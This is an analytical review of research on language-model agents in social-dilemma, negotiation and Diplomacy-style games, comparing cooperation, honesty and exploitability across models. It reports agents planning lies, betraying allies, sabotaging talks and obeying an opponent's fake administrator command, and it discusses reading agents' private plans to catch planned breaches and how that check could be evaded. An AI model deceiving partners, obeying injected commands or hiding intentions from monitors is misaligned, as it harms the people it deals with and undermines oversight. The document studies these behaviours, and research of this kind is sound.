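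The 23 percent welfare in the disaster game is also less encouraging than it looks. If all 64 players defect, they earn 64 points in total. The worst possible total is 33, which occurs when 31 players contribute and just miss the threshold. The best is 160. Universal defection therefore scores

$$\frac{64-33}{160-33} \approx 24\%,$$

so the reported figure is no evidence of leftover cooperation. In groups of four, universal defection would score only 14 percent, and the 57 percent that these groups achieved does require successful cooperation.

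The researchers repeated the simulation with weaker and stronger pressure to copy successful peers. Welfare in groups of 64 never rose above 26 percent, and groups of four always did better. In the common-resource game with groups of four, stronger pressure reduced the Collective share to 12 percent but raised welfare to 94 percent. Gemini's Selfish strategies had taken over, and they manage the resource well in small groups, so welfare could not be inferred from the agents' instructions alone.

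### How much of the size effect is in the payoffs?

It would be easy to conclude that the models behave worse in large groups, but the games themselves also change. In the public goods game, a player who defects keeps one point and loses its share of the doubled contribution, so its net gain is

$$1-\frac{2}{n}.$$

An agent gains 0.5 points for each point it withholds in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64, because contributors get back half their contribution in the small group and only 3 percent in the large one. The incentive to defect is therefore almost twice as strong in the large group, even if the models reason in the same way.

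The other two games have similar effects. In the common-resource game, one greedy player in an otherwise restrained group of four reduces the next round's stock by 16 percent. In a group of 64, the reduction is less than 1 percent, so the damage hardly affects the greedy player. In the disaster game, a contribution changes the result only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. If each other player contributes with probability one half, the chance of this is 37.5 percent in a group of four and about 10 percent in a group of 64.

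Multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2 in the group of 64 would keep the temptation in the public goods game at 0.5. But full cooperation would then earn each player 32 points instead of 2, so the larger group would have far more to gain by cooperating. No multiplier keeps both the temptation and the gain from cooperating constant as the group grows. The fixed multiplier is a reasonable model of an online service, where one user's share of the harm shrinks as more users join, but it can't show how much of the decline comes from the strategies and how much from the payoffs. Running the large groups with several multipliers would help to separate the two.

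Willis and colleagues offer another explanation for the better results in small groups. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective agents, whose high payoffs then encourage others to copy them. If these chance groupings were important, their effect should weaken when each agent plays more games per generation, because its luck averages out. But when the researchers raised the number of games from four to sixteen, the Collective shares in groups of four hardly changed, at 40, 19 and 54 percent. The payoffs and the greater influence that one player in four has over the others' next moves may be enough to explain the results.

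### Pairs instead of crowds

Aggressive strategies do less well when agents meet in pairs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write Aggressive, Cooperative and Neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0. He then simulated populations of 12 agents in which attitudes that earned higher payoffs tended to spread until only one attitude was left.

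He tested each model with three styles of prompt, for twelve combinations in total. When the three attitudes started with equal shares, cooperation won most often in ten combinations, and a Neutral attitude narrowly won in the other two. When eight of the twelve agents started out Aggressive, aggression took over in 12 to 65 percent of runs, below the 67 percent expected if payoffs had made no difference.

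Mistakes weakened the cooperators' resistance. When each move had a 10 percent chance of turning into its opposite, an Aggressive majority won in 52 to 77 percent of runs. The figure exceeded 67 percent in only three of the twelve combinations. Cooperative strategies that retaliate can respond to an accidental defection as if it were deliberate, and each response lowers both players' scores.

GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both studies, with nearly opposite results. In pairs, its Aggressive strategies from the standard prompt earned only about 1.1 points a round against Cooperative ones, which earned 3 with each other. In the groups of 64, the same model's Selfish strategies made up 65 percent of the final population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the disaster game. The comparison is imperfect because "aggressive" and "selfish" are different instructions, but the results would make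 sense if players can retaliate against a specific defector in a pair but not in an anonymous crowd.

The advantage of cooperation in pairs also depends on how much effort goes into the aggressive strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar had the models criticise and rewrite their own strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the average payoff of Aggressive strategies from 61 to 91 percent of what Cooperative ones earned. In games without mistakes, Aggressive majorities then took over in 59 percent of runs, up from 12 percent. But the rewritten Aggressive strategies had become more successful partly by cooperating more, and earned 2.4 points a round against each other, not far below the 3 points of full cooperation.

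Earlier work had found that the direction of change varies by model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donor game over ten generations. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Selection may not fully explain these changes, because new agents also wrote new strategies in each generation and might have drifted in one direction regardless of who survived.

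### A newcomer the others can talk to

The agents in all these evolving populations followed fixed programs or strategies, and those in the large groups couldn't discuss the problem with a selfish player. Agents can do this in an older simulation called GovSim, where five of them share a resource such as a fish stock and decide each month how much to harvest. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to establish a sustainable harvest, then added a selfish fifth. In their example run, the newcomer took a large amount in the fourth month. The others discussed the problem with it, and it harvested less in the following months.

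Instead of telling GovSim agents whose welfare to serve, researchers can tell each agent that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of prompt, and Yadav and colleagues cite it as having made cooperation more sustainable. It may help agents that want to cooperate but misjudge how much they can safely take.

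Piatti and colleagues present the newcomer's shift to cooperation as an example of a successful run. It shows that conversation can persuade a selfish agent to cooperate, but one run can't show how often this happens. The newcomer was also a language model that read the others' arguments and could respond to them. The conquest policy in the Welfare Diplomacy exploiter chose its moves without reading any messages, so no argument from its neighbours could have changed what it did.

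## Do language-model negotiators keep their word and notice when others do not?

In the GovSim example, the selfish newcomer cut its harvest after the others discussed the problem with it. Talk can help in this way only if agents' words have some connection to their later moves. That connection can fail because an agent breaks its word, because its partners don't notice the breach, or because they notice and carry on as before. All three happened in Welfare Diplomacy. Exploiters attacked neighbours they had promised peace, and most victims went on calling them peaceful. Austria noticed Germany's aggression but disbanded its last unit anyway.

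An agent can score poorly because it is dishonest, because it misses other agents' lies, or because it detects them but doesn't respond. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy. Making an agent more honest won't protect it from liars, and better lie detection helps only if the agent acts on what it detects.

### Bargaining over a package deal

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) turned an exercise from negotiation courses into a test for language models. The construction-project game described earlier comes from this paper. Each of its six agents has private scores and a minimum it should accept. One party wants to build something such as an airport, another supplies the budget, and the other four include likely beneficiaries, environmentalists and opponents. A deal consists of one option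 for each of five issues, and about 55 of the 720 possible deals are acceptable.

The developer opens by proposing the package it likes best. The agents then speak one at a time for 24 turns, and each sees only the last six messages. Before speaking, an agent can use a private scratchpad to calculate its scores, guess what the others want and plan ahead. At the end, the developer proposes a final package, and a program checks, without a vote, whether it gives the developer, the funder and at least three of the other parties their minimum scores.

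In the standard version, all six agents are prompted to look for a balanced deal. In other versions, one or more are prompted to be greedy, or one is prompted to sabotage the talks. A saboteur scores best if there is no deal, and is advised to isolate one party by backing packages that party will oppose but others might support. The other agents aren't told that anyone has different instructions.

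GPT-4, the best model in the original study, reached an acceptable deal in 81 percent of standard games, compared with 20 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did worse whenever some agents were greedy or hostile. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with two other models, playing 20 games with each line-up. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal.

| Line-up | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
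|---|---|---|---|
| All told to compromise | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| One greedy environmental group | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Greedy developer | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two greedy beneficiaries | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

Some of these differences could easily be luck, since 55 and 80 percent differ by only five games. The most consistent result is the damage from a greedy developer, who has both a veto and the last word. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say they confirmed that greedy and hostile agents harm the group, but neither of their models made fewer deals when a saboteur was present.

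Their better evidence is how the agents divided the gains. The greedy environmental group ended about 13 points above the group's average with GPT-4o mini and 25 above it with Qwen, and the saboteur's assigned target did worse than it otherwise would have. A high deal rate can indicate successful sabotage, because the usual rule lets a package pass with one party below its minimum. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore required deals in games with a saboteur to satisfy all five other parties. If Carrasco Pollo and colleagues kept the usual rule, their deal rates for these games aren't comparable with the original ones.

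The sum, minimum and product of the scores mostly moved together in the replication, but whether they rose or fell depended on the model. The total value of the proposals fell by almost 6 points a turn with Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that rarely reached a deal, and rose by about 0.9 points a turn with a strong model.

The replication also weakened the case for using these games to rank models. Mistral-Small reached a deal in 80 percent of the original games but in none of those with a different story and scoring table, while Qwen still reached one in 80 percent of the changed games. In one simple program, each party takes the previous package and improves it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until the package meets its minimum. This program beat GPT-4o mini in all four games tested and satisfied all six parties more often than GPT-4 did. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also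 found errors in the original scoring code that could have inflated the earlier success rates. One lowered the developer's minimum by 10 points.

None of these games tests whether agents keep their word, because they end with the deal and nobody has to carry it out.

### Planned lies and changes of mind

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents say they will do with what they actually do. Groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first writes a private plan stating its intended move and what it will tell the others. The agents then announce their moves publicly, one after another, and make their actual moves in private. Afterwards they see everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs, and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each agent's ratings are added to its own prompt for the next round.

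An agent breaks its word when its move differs from its announcement. Its private plan helps show why. An agent that planned and announced a cheap meal but then ordered an expensive one changed its mind. If it had planned to order the expensive meal, its announcement was a lie.

The meals come from the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 points to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each earns 5 − 2 = 3, and if all five order the expensive dish, each earns 10 − 8 = 2. But each person always gains by switching to the expensive dish, because it adds 5 points of enjoyment and only 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill.

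The other games create different temptations:

- In the El Farol game, people who go to a bar earn 10 points each if fewer than half the group goes and lose 5 otherwise. Staying at home earns nothing.
- In the fishing game, each player catches up to five fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone except the volunteers earns a point if at least one person volunteers and loses 5 if nobody does. Volunteers earn nothing.
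- The public goods game multiplies contributions by 1.5.
- In the weakest-link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, and effort is costly.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The number in brackets is the share of those breaches that the agents had planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
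| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Over all eighteen combinations, agents broke 49 percent of their announcements and had planned about four-fifths of those breaches. Shi and colleagues conclude that broken announcements are mostly planned, which is true overall but not in every game. When GPT-5.2 broke an announcement in the volunteer's dilemma, it had nearly always changed its plan after receiving the other agents' announcements. No model kept or broke its announcements consistently across games. Llama, for example, broke almost every announcement in the diner's dilemma but only a tenth in the fishing game.

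Agents can break their word without betraying anyone. In the diner's dilemma, Llama's agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, almost the best possible result for the group. GPT-5.2's agents broke their word about as often, but they always ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points. In El Farol, Llama's agents nearly always said they were going to the bar and then stayed at home. They earned nothing, although two of them could have gone and earned 10 points each.

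Agents can also keep their word without cooperating. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last, but its average payoff ended at 5.03, and contributing nothing earns 5. Its agents had learned to announce truthfully that they would keep their tokens. Claude's broken announcements also fell, from 100 percent to 8 percent, but its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 for full cooperation.

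The prompts may have encouraged lying. The agents' instructions were to maximise their own results, to plan their move and their announcement separately, and to remember that the final choice was private and determined their real payoff. The announcements were statements of intent, and nobody had asked for a promise. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, and they advise against using these rates as estimates for AI systems in everyday use.

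### Distrusting a partner and losing anyway

When Shi and colleagues had different models play the diner's dilemma together, the payoffs became very unequal. The table shows the results for one agent playing with four agents that run another model.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent speaks first: its payoff / theirs | Lone agent speaks last: its payoff / theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 / 2.37 | 0.23 / 2.68 |
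| Llama | Claude | 0.02 / 2.62 | −0.10 / 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 / 2.60 | 6.31 / 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 / 1.95 | 5.54 / 1.98 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.01 / 2.00 |

The rows with four Llama agents work as a test of exploitability, though Shi and colleagues didn't design them as one. A Llama agent playing only with other Llama agents earns 2.99 points. A GPT agent that replaces it and speaks last earns 6.31, a gain of about 3.3 out of a possible 3.8, and each of the four remaining Llama agents loses more than a point. Tests with copies of the same model did not reveal this weakness, and Llama scored best of the three models in them.

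Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as a way to coordinate, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. On this account, Llama relies on the others' promises to order cheap meals and ends up paying for their expensive ones.

The trust ratings don't fit this account well. When Llama played with four GPT agents, it rated their trustworthiness between 1.2 and 1.8 on average, where 1 means that a player will definitely lie or defect. It had noticed the deception and partly adjusted to it, so its failure was mostly in not responding enough. If the GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's payoff of 0.82 implies that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 percent of rounds, compared with almost every round when it played with other Llama agents. Each of those cheap orders lowered its payoff by 3.8 points,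 and it would have earned 2 by always ordering the expensive dish.

Llama did even worse against Claude. According to the paper's tables, the four Claude agents were deceptive in only 14 percent of rounds when Llama spoke first, and Llama's trust in them rose from about 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the late ones. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish, so they must usually have announced it openly. Llama still ordered the cheap one about half the time. Detecting lies better would have helped Llama little, because the Claude agents mostly told the truth and Llama didn't act on what they said.

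A high trust rating isn't a sign of cooperation either. When one GPT agent joined four Claude agents and spoke first, the Claude agents' trust in it rose from 2.8 to 4.1, although everyone was still ordering the expensive dish and earning 2. The agents evidently rated each other on whether the agent being rated did what it had announced.

Payoff gaps can also arise without anyone being exploited. A Claude agent that spoke last among four Llama agents in El Farol earned 8.55 points a round, while the others earned about 0.04. They were avoiding the bar anyway, so the Claude agent did not lower their payoffs by going. The detailed results list this gap as 8.51 points, although the conference abstract by Shi and colleagues gives 5.00 as the largest gap in the study and the text of the paper puts the gaps in El Farol below 0.40.

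One combination of models reverses the general pattern. In the diner's dilemma, two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents averaged 4.38 points, while the GPT agents averaged 1.53. The GPT agents could have scored that low only if they often ordered the cheap dish, which they never did in all-GPT groups. Until someone explains or repeats this result, it is safer to conclude that mixing models can leave some agents with much lower scores than that a particular model will always do worse.

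### Promises in Diplomacy

The dispute over planned lies and changes of mind is older than these experiments. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, won at Diplomacy more through strategy than through cooperation. It combined a fairly small language model with a program that planned its moves. Meta's researchers described it as largely honest because it based its messages on the moves it was planning at the time, though it could revise the plan later. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *AI deception*, citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea and then assured England that it would defend that sea. If events happened in that order, a later change of plan does not explain the false assurance.

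Duffy and colleagues measured how often four newer models kept their promises in the next set of orders. The models were Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small, all from 2025, and each played eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in each model's messages and sorted them by type, and another judged whether the model had kept them. By this count, Gemini broke 35 percent of its promises, Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent, and the other two fell in between.

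How often promises were broken depended more on the type of promise than on the model. The models broke 10 to 30 percent of promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78 percent of promises to attack together and 66 to 76 percent of promises to support another unit. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models recognize which promises would limit their freedom most, and break those.

A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires an order that names the right units and provinces. Invalid support orders were a known problem in this software, and between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the "betrayals" were probably mistakes. A mistake can make an ally's attack fail just as a deliberate betrayal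 can, but the two need different remedies.

The judge is also a source of error. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different settings agreed 84 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, and Duffy and colleagues didn't report a comparison with human judges.

They also tested how easily a player can repair bad relations by talking. In their setup, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey was told to improve its relations using a particular method. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had almost no effect. Lies persuaded another power to soften its view in about 11 percent of cases, and sincere apologies also worked better than those appeals. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked best, at 31 percent.

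The fake command points to a weakness that the theory of agreements doesn't cover, which is that a language model may obey an opponent's instruction simply because it looks like an instruction. A player in game theory can believe a false promise, but it still chooses its moves for its own benefit. However, a softer view of Turkey isn't yet a change of policy, and another model might have resisted better.

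### Deceiving a partner without breaking the deal

Diplomacy demands so much tactical skill that it is hard to separate bad faith from bad play. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) created a simpler conquest game based on Risk. Four players compete for twelve territories. Each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent. Players can also strengthen an opponent's territory by placing troops on it, which gives them something valuable to offer, but nothing enforces the deals they make.

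O'Neill and colleagues compared three kinds of player from the same 82 starting positions: people, Gemini 3.1 Pro and "reference agents" (a mixture of six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI). They used GPT-5.2 to extract the deals from the conversations and a program to check whether players carried them out. They also used GPT-5.2 to look for deception, based on the private reasons the agents gave for their messages. People gave no such reasons, so there is no comparable deception figure for them.

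| Player | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception | Deals accepted without a counteroffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | – | 56.3% |
| Reference agents | 22.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 31.2% | 79.8% |

The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners than language models. The difference is clear for Gemini, but the gap between people and the reference agents could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

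Gemini kept more of its agreements than the reference agents but deceived its partners more often. Both are possible because a player can mislead a partner without breaking an agreement. In one game, Yellow formed an alliance with Blue while hiding that their objectives conflicted. After Blue broke the alliance, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several more turns, and then betrayed Blue to win. Anyone checking only whether Yellow kept its agreements would have missed most of the deception until the final move.

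O'Neill and colleagues then changed the reference agents' prompts and ran 162 games with each version.

| Prompt | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% | 93.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Propose deals in your own favour | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 95.1% |
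| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% | 90.0% |
| Stay with one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% | 89.9% |

Prompting the agents to deceive quadrupled their rate of deception, and they won about 53 games instead of 36. Yet their partners reached deals with them almost exactly as often as before. Either the partners didn't notice that the agents often lied, or they noticed and made deals anyway. The published figures don't show which failure occurred, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure what the partners believed.

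Lying wasn't clearly better than bargaining harder, however. Agents that asked for more troops won about 50 games, three fewer than the deceivers, and kept their agreements about as often as agents with the original prompt. The models agree to nearly everything, so harder bargaining seems to get much of what lying does. People made more counteroffers than the models and closed fewer deals, although the paper gives both 73.5 and 83.5 percent for the share they closed. They also rarely promised troops to an opponent, doing so in about one in sixteen deals, compared with roughly one in three for the reference agents.

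Agents that stayed with one partner were the most honest and reliable. Their win rate dropped from 22.2 percent to 16.7 percent, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Only one player can win, so a loyal ally helps a partner who must eventually lose or beat it. This game is therefore better for studying how agents treat a deal than whether honesty raises the group's welfare.

### What detection would need

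Noticing a broken promise after the event is mostly record-keeping. A player has to know what its partner promised, see what the partner did and compare the two. Shi and colleagues gave their agents the full record of each round, and the agents generally rated liars as untrustworthy. In Diplomacy, everyone sees all the orders, but someone has to work out which orders a loosely worded promise would require. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, a player may never see whether an ally carried out a promised attack on a third party in a distant region.

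Spotting a false offer before accepting it is harder, because nobody has broken the deal yet. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan et al., 2025), a study of how people deceive each other in Diplomacy, presents a method for doing this. A program converts the deal proposed in a message into specific moves, then uses an agent trained to evaluate positions to estimate what each side would gain or lose. This is counterfactual reasoning because it compares possible outcomes, such as one in which both players keep the deal and one in which only the recipient does.

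Suppose France makes England one of two offers, and each country has a 15 percent chance of winning without a deal. The numbers are invented.

| | Both keep the deal: France / England | France breaks it: France / England |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | 18% / 19% | 26% / 8% |
| Second offer | 18% / 17% | 18.5% / 14% |

The first offer looks better to England if France is honest, but France would gain 8 percentage points by breaking its word, which would leave England far worse off than with no deal. The second offer is less attractive but much safer. Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviator makes this comparison from the deviator's side when it decides whether to break a contract, and a potential victim can make the same calculation before signing.

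A strong temptation doesn't prove that France is lying, since an honest player might make the same offer. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore combine the estimated gains with features of the message's wording. Their method identified human lies with high precision (most of the messages it flagged were deceptive), whereas a language model used for comparison also flagged many truthful messages. The method needs a good estimate of what each position is worth. Researchers can train a model to estimate this for Diplomacy, but this would be much harder for an ordinary business negotiation.

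False alarms matter because most negotiations are honest. The reference agents in O'Neill and colleagues' game were deceptive in about 20 percent of negotiations. At that rate, a detector that catches 80 percent of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of honest ones would give 16 correct warnings and 16 false ones per 100 negotiations. If only 5 percent were deceptive, it would give 4 correct warnings and 19 false ones. An agent that walked away after every warning would then lose far more honest partners than dishonest ones.

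Whoever runs an agent can also read its private plans, which its partners cannot see. About four-fifths of the breaches in Shi and colleagues' same-model games already appeared in these plans, so a program that read each plan before the announcement could have caught most of them. It would have missed breaches where the agent changed its mind after writing its plan, which made up nearly all of GPT-5.2's breaches in the volunteer's dilemma. It would also stop working if agents learned to leave their intentions out of their plans.

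Even a perfect detector would only help agents notice that a partner is breaking its word, and they could still fail to act on it. Llama had its negative assessment of the GPT agents in its prompt at the start of each new round, but still ordered enough cheap meals to finish well behind them. Researchers could test whether agents act on such information by correctly warning them that a partner will break the deal and measuring how often they change their move. None of these studies reports such a test.

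## Can an agent be ready to compromise and still hard to exploit?

A partner can exploit an agent without lying or breaking a promise, by insisting on the deal that is best for the partner. Giving in rewards the insistence, but refusing can destroy a deal that would have benefited both sides. The choice is hardest when the partner may sincerely have a different idea of what is fair.

### Two ideas of a fair deal

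Suppose A and B can agree on one of two deals. The unequal deal pays A 12 points and B 3, while the equal deal pays each of them 6. If they fail to agree, each gets 2. The unequal deal has the higher total payoff (15 against 12), and the equal deal has the higher minimum (6 against 3). The equal deal is also the Nash bargaining solution, which Kramár and colleagues used in their Diplomacy agents, because the players' gains over the no-deal payoff multiply to 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 10 × 1 = 10 for the unequal deal.

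Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this kind of conflict in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, where each side follows a defensible rule for choosing among good outcomes but the rules differ. They consider companies that train their agents separately without agreeing on a common rule. The sum and the minimum are both impartial, meaning that each would rank the outcomes the same way if the players swapped places. Yet if A insists on the sum and B on the minimum, each gets 2 points, less than they would have got by accepting the other's rule. The two neighbours in Theorem 2 of *Welfare Diplomacy*, who want the same center, risk a similar failure.

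Symmetric games are easier. If one deal gives the players (3, 2) and the other gives them (2, 3), every impartial rule selects a fair coin toss, which gives each player 2.5 on average. In the game between A and B, a fair coin toss gives A 9 and B 4.5 on average, and B can reasonably ask why A should get twice as much.

### Refusing some of the time

If B accepts whatever rule its partner names, A should name the sum even if it doesn't believe in it, because A then gets 12 points instead of 6. If B never accepts the unequal deal, A gains nothing by pretending, but B gets only 2 points with a partner who sincerely insists on the sum.

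B can also refuse the unequal deal with some probability $p$. A partner who insists on that deal then earns $12(1-p) + 2p = 12 - 10p$ on average, and B earns $3(1-p) + 2p = 3 - p$.

| Chance that B refuses | A's average from insisting | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

If B refuses with probability 0.6, a pretender gains nothing by insisting, because A averages the same 6 points as in the equal deal. If B refuses slightly more often, a pretender does worse by insisting than by taking the equal deal. With a sincere partner, refusing with probability 0.6 gives B 2.4 points on average, more than the 2 it would get by always refusing but less than the 3 it would get by always giving in. *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of random refusal as the typical way to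 enforce fairness.

Whether the policy benefits B depends on its partners. Suppose a share $s$ of them sincerely insist on the sum, and the rest insist only when they gain by it. If B always gives in, it earns 3 from everyone. If it refuses just over 60 percent of the time, it earns about 2.4 from the sincere partners and 6 from the others, or about $6 - 3.6s$ on average. Refusing is therefore better unless more than five in six partners are sincere.

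The policy works only if A knows about it and believes B will follow it. Once A makes the demand, B gets 3 points by accepting and 2 by refusing, so a purely self-interested player wouldn't carry out the threat to refuse, but a program that follows a fixed rule can. Even then, if A can take the same demand to another partner after each refusal without penalty, it will eventually get its 12 points.

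Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives a more general principle: an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than under the bargain it considers fair. In the post's example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Full cooperation yields (12, 12) points, and constant defection yields (8, 8). The first agent considers (12, 12) fair, while the second considers (11, 13) fair. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), it would give its partners a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. It can safely accept (10, 11), because the partner then gets less than the 12 points it would get under (12, 12). A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formalises the principle by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself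 exploited.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposes giving each player exactly what the other considers fair for it. In the game between A and B, that means 6 points for A and 3 for B. They could do this with a lottery that picks the unequal deal one time in three, the equal deal one time in six and the fallback half the time. B does better than the 2.4 it gets by refusing alone, and A still gains nothing by insisting. Another commenter objects that A loses nothing by insisting either, so even slight spite or carelessness could lead it to do so. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by reducing the partner's payoff with every step away from fairness.

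### Agents that follow more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues tested a different remedy, which they call a norm-adaptive policy. They started from an existing algorithm that learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishment when the partner defects. The original algorithm defines cooperation as maximising the sum of the payoffs, but in their version the designer can use any welfare measure, or a list of several.

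An agent with a list of welfare measures starts by following one of them. If its partner's moves suggest a different measure, the agent picks again from the list. If the moves look like defection, it punishes the partner. An agent with only one measure may punish a partner that is cooperating by a different measure, which happened in one of the games.

In that game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. Players must step on one kind of coin together to collect it. Always collecting these coins gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. The other kind belongs to a single player, so the disadvantaged player can use it to catch up. Stastny and colleagues trained agents to maximise either the sum of the players' rewards or an "inequity-averse" measure, which subtracts a penalty for gaps between the players' accumulated rewards. They then paired agents that had trained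 separately. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the measures, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| One player's measures | Partner uses the sum | Partner is inequity-averse | Partner can use both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two agents each used a single measure and those measures differed, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. The second score was probably higher because each agent's measure favoured its partner, so neither did anything the other would punish. In the first arrangement, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

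These scores don't show who benefited from the flexibility. An agent that can follow both measures ends up following the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Partners who expect this have a reason to be inflexible. In the game between A and B, the choice between insisting on one's own rule and being flexible has these payoffs, if two flexible players toss a coin:

| | B insists | B is flexible |
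|---|---|---|
| A insists | 2, 2 | 12, 3 |
| A is flexible | 6, 6 | 9, 4.5 |

Each player does better by being flexible if the other insists, and by insisting if the other is flexible, as in the game of Chicken. Flexibility makes it less likely that both players insist and fail to agree, but it doesn't determine which one gives way.

### Does the trade-off depend on what agents can check?

Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can escape this trade-off entirely. Suppose both deals are Nash equilibria, and A plays its part in the unequal deal while B plays its part in the equal one. B can get at most 3 points against A's strategy, because otherwise B would gain by abandoning the unequal deal. For the same reason, A can get at most 6 against B's. The best they can do is therefore (6, 3), the result of the lottery above. If either player gets more than that, the other has made it profitable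 for them to insist.

This is only an upper limit. Stastny and colleagues also prove that agents that permanently punish any departure can do much worse, because each mistakes the other's idea of fairness for a breach. Good communication can bring the agents up to the limit but, according to the paper, not beyond it.

Better information about the partner can protect B from pretenders, but the limit still applies to the owners' choice of agents. Suppose that B can read A's program and tell whether A would have settled for the equal deal. B could then accept the unequal deal from sincere partners, earning 3 points instead of 2.4, and refuse it from pretenders, so A would gain nothing by pretending. But A's owner could gain by building an agent that sincerely insists on the sum, since such an agent earns 12 points instead of 6. Checking the agent's sincerity doesn't stop the owner from choosing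 whichever rule earns the most points.

B would have to check whether A's owner chose the rule without knowing whom it would favour. One way to show this is to apply the same rule to many deals. If the unequal deal gave A 12 points half the time and B 12 points the other half, maximising the sum would give each of them 7.5 points on average, and both would prefer it to equal deals. B would soon notice if A argued for maximising the sum when that gave A 12 points, but for maximising the minimum when A would get only 3 from the sum.

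The agents in Damer and Gini's *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents* keep such a record. They play a sequence of randomly generated games, each only once, and track how much the opponent values its own payoff relative to theirs. They needed few games to achieve cooperation, but they were learning whether the opponent would cooperate at all, which is easier to infer than the rule of fairness it follows.

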